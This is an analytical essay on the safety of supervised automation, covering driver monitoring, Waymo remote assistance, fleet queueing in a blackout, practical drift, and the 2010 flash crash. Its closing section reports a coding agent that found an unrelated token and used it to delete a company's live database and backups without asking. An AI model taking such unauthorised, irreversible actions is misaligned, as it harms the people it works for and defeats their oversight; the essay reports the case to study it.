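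How quickly a person responds depends partly on what they were doing beforehand. Research described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) measured drivers' response times to a hazard after they had looked at something inside the car. Drivers took 2 seconds on average after glances longer than 1.6 seconds, and 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels 17 metres in that extra half-second.

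### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt largely with industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators usually have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it can't handle a situation, and Bainbridge argues that people are badly placed to do either.

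Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice, and the situation is likely to be unusual and demand more skill than normal running. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, but has no time to build one in an emergency. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

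Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s showed that even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm could do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. And if a company uses a computer because it decides faster than people can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise in simulators if that was impractical. Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

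Later experiments suggest that boredom is only part of the problem. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), whose work the NTSB cites, had people carry out two flying tasks by hand while an automatic system managed the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four in five when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, they noticed nearly all the failures. People seem to look less often at whatever has been working well, which is usually sensible. Telling them to pay attention, as Uber told its operators before the Tempe crash, may therefore not change much.

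Calculations that treat the supervisor as an independent safeguard are unreliable, because supervisors can miss more errors when they have less to do. Suppose an automated system makes one dangerous error an hour and its supervisor misses 10 percent of them, so 0.1 errors an hour get through. An upgrade then cuts the errors to one every five hours, but the supervisor, with less to do, now misses 60 percent. The rate of errors that get through rises to 0.12 an hour. If the upgrade had cut the errors to one every hundred hours, no more than 0.01 an hour would get through even if the supervisor missed them all. The danger is therefore greatest when automation is reliable enough that supervisors stop paying attention but still makes enough errors to need supervision.

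### A better model and a worse team

Like downstream models, people who have adapted to a model's errors can do worse after an upgrade. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues had people play a game of spotting defective items on an assembly line. A simulated model advised them but made mistakes on certain kinds of item, and the players gradually learned which advice to ignore. When an update made the model more accurate but moved its mistakes to other kinds of item, the players' results got worse because they kept trusting its advice on items it used to judge correctly.

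The researchers measure the compatibility of a new model *h₂* with an old one *h₁* as

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both get right) / (cases that h₁ gets right)

Suppose the warehouse detector also labels objects on the remote operator's screen. The old version labels 80 of 100 objects correctly, and all 20 mistakes are in dim aisles, where the operator has learned to check every label, so operator and detector together are right every time. The new version labels 90 correctly, including everything in the dim aisles, but makes ten mistakes in bright aisles, where the operator trusts it, so together they are right only 90 times. The new version is right on 70 of the 80 objects the old one labeled correctly, a compatibility of 87.5 percent.

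Bansal and colleagues propose training the new model with an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old one got right. In tests on data about reoffending, credit and hospital deaths, this could often make the models more compatible with little loss of accuracy. However, the game made the model's mistakes unusually easy to learn. When mistakes follow no visible pattern, people have less knowledge to lose when the model is updated, but they are also less able to correct the model before the update.

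In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments covering many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

### The school bus in Austin

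On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives the order of events:

1. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
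3. The robotaxi sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The robotaxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

There was no crash. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, so the robotaxi's violation was not unusual on that street. But the robotaxi had already stopped correctly, and it moved only after getting an answer from a person whose job was to help it.

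The wording of the prompt was one weakness. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The assistant also only had to describe the scene, although the answer would determine whether the car drove past children. An assistant who had to choose between "wait" and "pass the bus" might have looked more carefully.

The assistant's view may have been another factor, but the NTSB has not yet described what the assistant saw. Strobing lights are dark between flashes, so a still picture or a very short clip could have shown them unlit, but a clear view from the front should have shown the stop arms.

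The car also gave the answer too much weight. Suppose the car's sensors indicate a 90 percent chance that the signals are active, odds of 9 to 1, and assistants answer correctly 98 percent of the time. An answer of "No" multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.98, which leaves a 16 percent chance that the signals are active. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay where it is unless the chance is below about 1 percent. A second "No" would reduce it to about 0.4 percent, but only if the second assistant's errors were independent of the first's, which is unlikely if both look at the same unclear picture.

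A better question or a better view might have prevented the violation, so all three interactions were probably unsafe, though the evidence about the view is thin. Giving the answer less authority looks most useful, because it would help no matter why the answer was wrong. For example, the car could stay put until its own sensors also indicated that the signals were off. But a car that mistook another vehicle for a school bus might then wait a long time, which is the kind of problem remote assistance exists to solve.

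### The recall and the second inquiry

Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some of them stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on too early. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an older feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way. The older feature had not caused this behaviour with the previous predictions, so the hazard came from combining the feature with the new prediction method.

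Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November that gave priority to waiting for the bus. But Austin's school district told CBS News that the company received its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January. The correction may have worked as intended on 12 January, since the robotaxi waited for an answer from remote assistance, but changing the priority between two software functions could not prevent that answer from being wrong.

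NHTSA had asked Waymo about this possibility five weeks earlier. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required the company to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, the criteria by which the software or an assistant could decide to proceed, and how it designed changes to the assistants' interface.

Austin's school district also asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses, and the company refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend operations when there is documented proof that its cars are breaking traffic rules. No agreed criteria existed, so the decision was left to Waymo, which would lose business by stopping.

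In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations had happened after the correction was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation.

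### Two Ford crashes

Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed. On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the system hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before the impact. The NTSB found that limits in several parts of the system coincided.

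| Part | Limit or duty | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Does not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph | Car at about 75 mph | Car at about 72 mph |
| Emergency braking | Needs high confidence from radar and camera together | Did not activate | Did not activate; sensors detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Driver monitoring | Tracks where the driver looks | Rated the driver attentive | Recorded the driver as looking at the road |
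| Driver | Must watch the road | Looked at the road for 1 of the last 5 seconds | Had been drinking and was probably using a phone |

Ford limited the cruise control because the sensors can mistake distant signs and bridges for stationary vehicles, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the limit. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to respond in such conditions either. The driver was therefore probably the only part of the system that could have prevented the crash at highway speed at night, and the monitoring system was supposed to keep the driver attentive.

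The driver-monitoring system warned drivers after they had looked away continuously for five seconds. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds normally restarted the count, so a driver could look away for 4.9 of every 5.1 seconds without a warning. In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively.

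Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, expects a car to warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. A stricter rule might not have prevented the crash, because he had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before it and had gone back to the screen.

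Two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring camera photographed the driver holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position and found that the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. Its process model included the direction of the driver's gaze but could not represent an object between the driver's eyes and the windscreen.

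The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond because they relied too much on the automation. In Philadelphia, the driver's estimated blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, and she was driving 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone, so she would have been dangerous in any car. But the NTSB also lists Ford's design as a contributing factor, because it allowed BlueCruise to run at that speed without its speed-limit function.

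Better instructions would probably not have prevented the overreliance. The NTSB found no sign that unfamiliarity with the system was a factor in San Antonio or Philadelphia, and it explains that drivers learn to leave more to the automation as they drive without incident. It cites research in which systems that let the driver share the steering centred the car less precisely in its lane but kept the driver more engaged. That benefit requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

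### The crash in Katy

People can also easily blame automation merely because it was on. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, according to Fortune (2026). Local authorities initially reported the same, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

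The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system. But data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

Which controller set the speed is therefore more informative than whether the system was on. The pedal data make a software error an unlikely explanation for the speed, but they don't show why the driver pressed the pedal, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the crash. He may have mistaken one pedal for the other, which also happens in cars without automation. The crash shouldn't count as an example of unsafe interaction with the assistance system until there is evidence that the system affected what he did.

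### Accidents that supervisors prevent

These cases are a biased sample for judging human oversight because they leave out the accidents that people prevented. If an accident in a supervised system began with an error by the automation, the supervisor did not prevent it, and that is true whether supervisors catch 10 percent of errors or 99 percent. A defender of human oversight could therefore argue that people prevent far more accidents than they contribute to, and these cases could not disprove it.

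Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 errors that would each cause an accident. Supervisors catch 950 of them but cause five accidents by intervening wrongly. Investigators then study 55 accidents, all of which involve a human failure, although there would have been 1,000 without the supervisors.

The records occasionally include successes too. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. But routine successes, such as an assistant correctly telling a car to wait for a bus, do not prompt investigations.

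To estimate how much supervisors help, researchers need to know how often supervisors could have intervened. Blad reports that a Waymo executive said the company's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, but that figure covers the whole United States, while the 23 incidents are from Austin alone. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which would give a proper rate of violations. To judge remote assistance, researchers would also need the number of prompts and the share of wrong answers.

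Accident counts are also unreliable. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported to NHTSA 2,439 incidents involving partial automation, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB attributes much of the difference to how manufacturers learn about crashes. Tesla's cars often transmit the information automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum post.

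Removing the people from these systems would probably make them less safe. BlueCruise would hit more stationary vehicles if nobody were watching. But the alternative for the two Ford drivers was to drive the cars themselves, and these investigations can't establish whether supervised automation is safer than that. A company could learn how well its remote assistants perform without waiting for accidents by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their work, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

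## Operating environments that change and are shared with other systems

Testing remote assistants on recorded scenes measures how well they answer on an ordinary day. If a thousand cars request help within the same few minutes, the answers may be just as good but come too late. The operating environment determines whether a company has to plan for such a surge.

An operating environment is dynamic if it changes after engineers finish their safety analysis. In the warehouse, for example, the floor wears smooth, new staff arrive, and a supplier switches to packaging that reflects less laser light. The environment is an ecosystem if its parts have different owners, who can change them without asking each other.

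The systems engineer Mark Maier proposed a widely used test for such arrangements in 1998. He calls a collection of systems a "system of systems" if each member could do useful work on its own (operational independence) and has its own managers, who run it for their own purposes (managerial independence). The robot's brake controller meets neither condition. The ordering software that assigns the robot's jobs meets both, because it would still be useful in a warehouse without robots and another firm runs it. Maier adds that these collections usually keep evolving and behave in ways that no member does alone. He calls those with no central authority and no agreed purpose "virtual". A city street is close to this type, since the city, the power company, the mobile networks, the fire department and thousands of drivers all affect it and nobody directs them all.

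When systems that work together have different owners, a safety analysis can become wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the ordering firm starts grouping jobs by aisle to save time. Robots that used to spread out over the building now crowd into one aisle with the workers who pack there. The warehouse staff haven't changed anything, so they have no reason to reopen the analysis, and the ordering firm may not know that one exists.

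### Rasmussen's boundaries

Much of the change inside an organisation is slow, and in 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described why it tends to go in one direction. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries. The business loses money if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the financial boundary, and staff push it away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pushes tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People notice costs and effort every day, but they usually can't tell how close they are to an accident.

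Extra layers of protection can hide that distance further. Suppose a warehouse's maintenance crew starts cleaning the scanner windows weekly instead of daily, because the camera will detect anyone the scanner misses. The shift manager starts dimming the lights at night, because the scanner doesn't need them. No accident follows either change. Each is reasonable as long as the other protection is intact, but neither the crew nor the manager knows what the other has done.

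In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. In Leveson's account, the immediate trigger was that a maintenance worker had left out a slip disk, a plate that should have blocked a pipe during washing. But under pressure to cut costs, the company had already turned off the refrigeration, postponed maintenance, cut the workforce and changed the rules for replacing workers between shifts. These decisions together made the plant dangerous, and Leveson concludes that if the disk had been in place, something else would have triggered an accident.

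The last claim is hard to prove, though a similar leak the year before, which did much less harm, gives it some support. Leveson's account fits Perrow's view that the disaster was avoidable, since a series of cost cuts can add up to a large mistake even if each looked small to the person who approved it.

### Practical drift and its measurement

Practical drift is the gradual, largely unnoticed movement of everyday operation away from the level of risk originally accepted. The term comes from Scott Snook's study of how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose a way to measure it in aviation systems that contain ML components. They distinguish practical drift, such as delaying a warning to save time, from operating environment drift, which happens outside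 the system's boundary, such as a change in the weather.

Their method starts from the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate. The safety case includes a model of how initiating events could lead to an accident and which barriers are meant to prevent it. Each barrier has an integrity, the probability that it works when needed. Engineers attach indicators to the events and barriers. Each indicator specifies what to count, over how many operations, and a threshold, for example "at most two failures in ten operations".

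The worked example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The hazard is straying too far from the centre line of the runway, and the accident is running off the side. One barrier disengages the network when it performs poorly, as it may when the runway markings are obscured. Denney and Pai use invented figures for a wet runway at dusk, in which this barrier works in 24 of 32 tests before deployment. The airport then wants to get aircraft off the runway faster, so operators let the aircraft stray further before disengaging the network. In the next ten operations, the barrier fails four times by the original standard.

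To update the estimate, Denney and Pai pool the tests with the operations. If *s* of *t* tests and *y* of *n* operations succeeded, the new estimate of the barrier's integrity is

(s + y) / (t + n) = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71

The four failures also imply that the markings were obscured four times, which raises the estimate for that event too.

| Quantity | Before deployment | After ten operations |
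|---|---|---|
| Barrier works when needed | 75% | 71% |
| Markings are obscured | 5% | 6.7% |
| Aircraft runs off the side, per operation | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

Denney and Pai calculate a risk ratio by dividing the current probability of the accident by the approved one. Here the ratio is about 1.49, but the risk is still in the same official category, so a regulator who looked only at the category would see no change. In the next step of the example, operators also delay emergency braking, and the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000. This is 15 times the approved figure and breaks the safety target, even though no aircraft may have left the runway.

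The method's most useful rule requires operators to keep counting failures by the original standard after they relax the barrier. If they counted by the relaxed standard instead, the record would omit some of the four failures and would no longer show the drift.

Most of the rise in the first step comes from the markings, whose estimated probability goes up by a third, while the barrier's estimated failure rate goes up by only a seventh. A risk ratio of 1.49 therefore mixes environment drift with practical drift, and someone has to separate them before deciding what to fix. The example also counts the six operations with visible markings as successes for the barrier, although they apparently did not test it. Without them, the barrier's estimated success rate would be 24 out of 36, or 67 percent. Pooling also dilutes the evidence that the barrier has got worse, because it assumes that the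 relaxed barrier is the same as the one in the tests.

Small samples cause false alarms too. Denney and Pai suggest a threshold of two failures in ten operations for this barrier. A barrier that still worked 75 percent of the time, as it did in the tests, would fail more than twice in about 47 percent of ten-operation samples. Operators who saw an alarm nearly half the time would probably learn to ignore it. Counting failures over more operations would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real drift.

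### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

Because investigators know that an accident happened, they can pick out the decisions that led to it and describe them as a drift. At the time, those decisions were among hundreds, many of which made the plant safer or had no effect. Perrow's complaint about official investigations also applies here, because nobody studies the plants that cut maintenance and had no disaster. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people thought an episode's ending had been more predictable if they already knew it.

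This is a serious objection to drift as an explanation of past accidents. Rasmussen's model predicts a direction of movement, and that prediction could in principle be wrong, but a case history chosen because it ended in disaster can't test it. Many adaptations are also improvements. Denney and Pai expect that operators can sometimes legitimately relax a barrier, and want their measurements to help identify which barriers can be relaxed.

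The objection is weaker against measurements planned in advance. If the approved risk, the indicators and the thresholds are written down before operation starts, a rising risk ratio is evidence of drift whether or not an accident follows. A clean accident record is a poor substitute for these measurements because it is likely even when the risk is well above the approved level. With the figures from the taxiing example, the chance of completing 1,000 operations without running off the runway is about 98 percent at the approved risk and about 79 percent at 15 times that risk.

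### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, at one point affecting 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. Three days after a large power outage, Waymo said in a public statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment,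 and they had worked in smaller outages.

Documents that California's utilities regulator collected afterwards give more detail. Waymo (2026) answered the regulator's questions in January. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, replied on behalf of the emergency services in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

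| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars have few problems with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a robotaxi that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped robotaxi delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
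| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a robotaxi blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the same fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stopped robotaxis |

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The filing describes delays but no injuries. The evening still counts as an accident because service was lost, and the late ambulance shows how it could have been worse.

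Some widely reported figures are wrong or disputed. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The larger number is a count of stops lasting at least two minutes. The cars made 1,593 of these, or nearly two each, and in more than 96 percent of cases the car later drove on by itself. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion. The company knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move, while the city counted at least four such incidents. The figure of 7,000 crossings is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it may include cars that crossed only after a long wait.

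The cause of the stops is not entirely settled either. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. A lost connection could explain some of the stops, but not a surge of requests, because a car without a connection can't send any. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge, so at least one serious obstruction had a cause other than the surge. The city says it is difficult to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage.

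If Waymo's account of the surge is right, the ML components may have made no wrong identifications. The cars reportedly recognised most dark signals, and they waited for answers as their designers intended. The hazard came from combining a cautious rule in every car with a team of limited size and an event that affected hundreds of cars at once.

### Twelve operators and a thousand cars

Such a combination can break down suddenly. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 12 remote operators, and each request takes one minute to handle. The operators can answer 12 × 60 = 720 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car sends a request about once every two hours, which makes 500 an hour in total, so the operators keep up with time to spare.

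Now the power fails, and each car needs confirmation after every ten minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 6,000 requests an hour. They can't keep moving, though, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't drive and so doesn't send new requests. The number of moving cars falls until they send only as many requests as the operators can answer. With *c* operators, a driving time *T* between requests and a handling time *s* per request,

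moving cars = c·T / s = 12 × 10 / 1 = 120

The other 880 cars are standing still. The operators release 12 cars a minute, so each car waits about 73 minutes for permission to drive for another ten minutes.

The queue builds up quickly. If every car is moving when the lights go out, the number still moving after *t* minutes is roughly

M(t) = 120 + 880·e^(−t/10)

Half the fleet has stopped after about eight and a half minutes. That leaves little time to notice the problem and call in more staff, so the cars and the operators are tightly coupled, although there is plenty of slack on a normal day.

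A staffing plan based on normal days would not predict this. The cars run the same software in the same blackout, so their requests are not independent. A common disturbance, meaning an event that reaches many units at the same time, makes their requests rise together. Independence was also the wrong assumption for the two detectors with the same weakness in dim aisles. If the cars did send their requests independently, the hourly total would vary around 500 with a standard deviation of about 22. A total of 720 would then be almost ten standard deviations away, and a planner could reasonably call it impossible.

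The same figures show how growth can use up a safety margin. Suppose the company started with 100 cars and the same 12 operators. In an identical blackout, those cars could send at most 600 requests an hour, and the operators would keep up. As the fleet grew to 1,000, the normal load rose from 50 requests an hour to 500, which the operators could still handle comfortably. But the company could no longer handle a blackout, even though it had relaxed no rules and every ordinary day had gone well. Something similar may have happened at Waymo, which said after the outage that it was adapting its confirmations to its current scale.

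The real fleet did far better than the imaginary one, since nearly all the cars that stopped eventually drove on. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) says about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, or about twice as many agents per car as in the example. Outsiders cannot put real request rates into the formula. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that when a US senator asked seven companies how often their remote assistants intervene, none disclosed it.

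The formula also leaves out the possibility that one robotaxi blocks another, which could make a real queue worse. Bryant Walker Smith noticed this happening in pictures of the outage. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive may give a car permission to go while another robotaxi is standing in front of it. The company would have to treat the cars as a group and work out which to release first.

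### Fewer requests or more operators

In the example, doubling the operators to 24 would raise the number of moving cars to only 240, and keeping the whole fleet moving would take at least 91 operators. Reducing the requests is much cheaper than hiring more operators. If the cars needed confirmation only once every 90 minutes of driving, the original 12 operators would be enough.

Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there request fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. These changes fit the cause that Waymo describes, but they relax a barrier, in Denney and Pai's sense, because a person will now check fewer crossings. Whether this is safe depends on how often remote assistants stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo has not published that number. Assistants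 can give wrong answers too, so the loss of safety may be small.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, proposes that the government require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The backup would need its own power, network connections and staff. The December outage that stopped Waymo's cars also increased the workload of the people who might have cleared them. Emergency dispatchers received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 percent more.

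Preparing for one disturbance doesn't necessarily help with the next. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and several automated vehicles stalled in traffic lanes despite advance planning. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some apparently ran out of battery power and that tow trucks could not get through the traffic, so some removals took three to four hours. Marking a blackout would not have helped. Having fewer cars on the road helps with many kinds of disturbance. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo said it had reduced its fleet before heavy rain flooded streets that day. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, but the company had warning of the storm, which it did not have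 with the substation fire.

The city had some warning before December. During an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. The calls are some evidence that the margin was shrinking before the accident, and this evidence doesn't depend on hindsight because the calls were a problem at the time. A state law now gives companies until 1 July 2026 to start connecting emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

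### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets had a related accident long before robotaxis. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint explanation that September.

An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together kept only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster, even though hardly anyone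 wanted to hold the contracts.

In STAMP's terms, the selling program had a wrong process model. It used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, which is reasonable when the volume comes from many separate buyers. As prices fell, other firms' programs paused or withdrew because the data had moved outside their normal limits. This protected each firm but left fewer buyers. Some shares then traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

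Another account, besides the regulators', involves Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015 US prosecutors charged him with manipulating the same futures market, partly by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. The disagreement is mostly about what started the fall, and it casts much less doubt on the point that the programs made it worse by reacting to each other.

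In both the crash and the San Francisco outage, a rule that protected each unit harmed the whole system when many units applied it together. The crash fits Maier's test better, because competing firms owned the trading programs and none could inspect or change the others'. Waymo owned all the stopped cars and wrote their rule, so it could have tested what hundreds of them would do in a blackout, whereas no trading firm could have run the equivalent test with its competitors' real programs.

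The 2010 crash is weaker evidence about machine learning, because the regulators' explanation doesn't depend on any component fitted to data. A simple written rule was enough to drive the selling. Learned components might make different firms' systems more similar if the firms train on the same data or rent the same model, but we can't learn from the crash how often those systems would react alike to an unusual event.

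The remedies also differ. The futures exchange's computers stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The stock exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. Pausing trading was safe because a share does no harm while nobody is trading it. But a stopped car can still block an ambulance, and nobody can undo a 40-minute delay.

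## Language-model agents connected to live computer systems

A language model that can type commands into a computer can do far more than the trading programs of 2010, which could do little except buy, sell, pause or withdraw. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and services. A surrounding program gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes, adds the results to its input, and repeats this until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

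The warehouse robot's planner can send the brake controller only a path and a target speed, so engineers can list in advance what passes between them. But an agent can call any service for which it has credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, whether it was given them or found them while working. If it can use 50 operations and a job takes five steps, there are 50⁵, or 312.5 million, possible sequences. Nobody can check them all, so the designers no longer fix the set of interactions in advance.

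The services usually have a web page for people and an application programming interface (API) for programs. The web page may ask users to confirm a deletion or let them undo it. The API often carries out requests immediately, on the assumption that an engineer wrote and tested the program beforehand. An agent decides on its commands as it works, as a person does, but sends them through the API, faster than anyone could read them. Some of these commands depend on things the agent hasn't checked.

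### The PocketOS data loss

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. The founder gave his account about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, which hosted the database, replied after recovering the data (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

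According to Crane, the agent was working on a test copy of the software when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a Railway storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds. At each step, one part of the system relied on a false assumption about another.

| Event | Assumption | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials in the test copy don't match | PocketOS: the agent will ask before doing anything drastic | It tried to remove the problem itself |
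| The agent finds a token elsewhere | PocketOS: only someone managing web domains will use this token | The agent could read the file |
| The token permits deletion | PocketOS: a token made for domains can change only domains | It opened the whole Railway account |
| The agent sends the deletion call | Railway: whoever sends an authorised request means it | Nobody had asked for a deletion |
| The backups disappear | PocketOS: backups survive the loss of the original | The same call put them out of reach |
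| PocketOS restores a three-month-old copy | PocketOS: nothing newer is recoverable | Railway recovered the newer data by 27 April |

Until the recovery, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories and emails.

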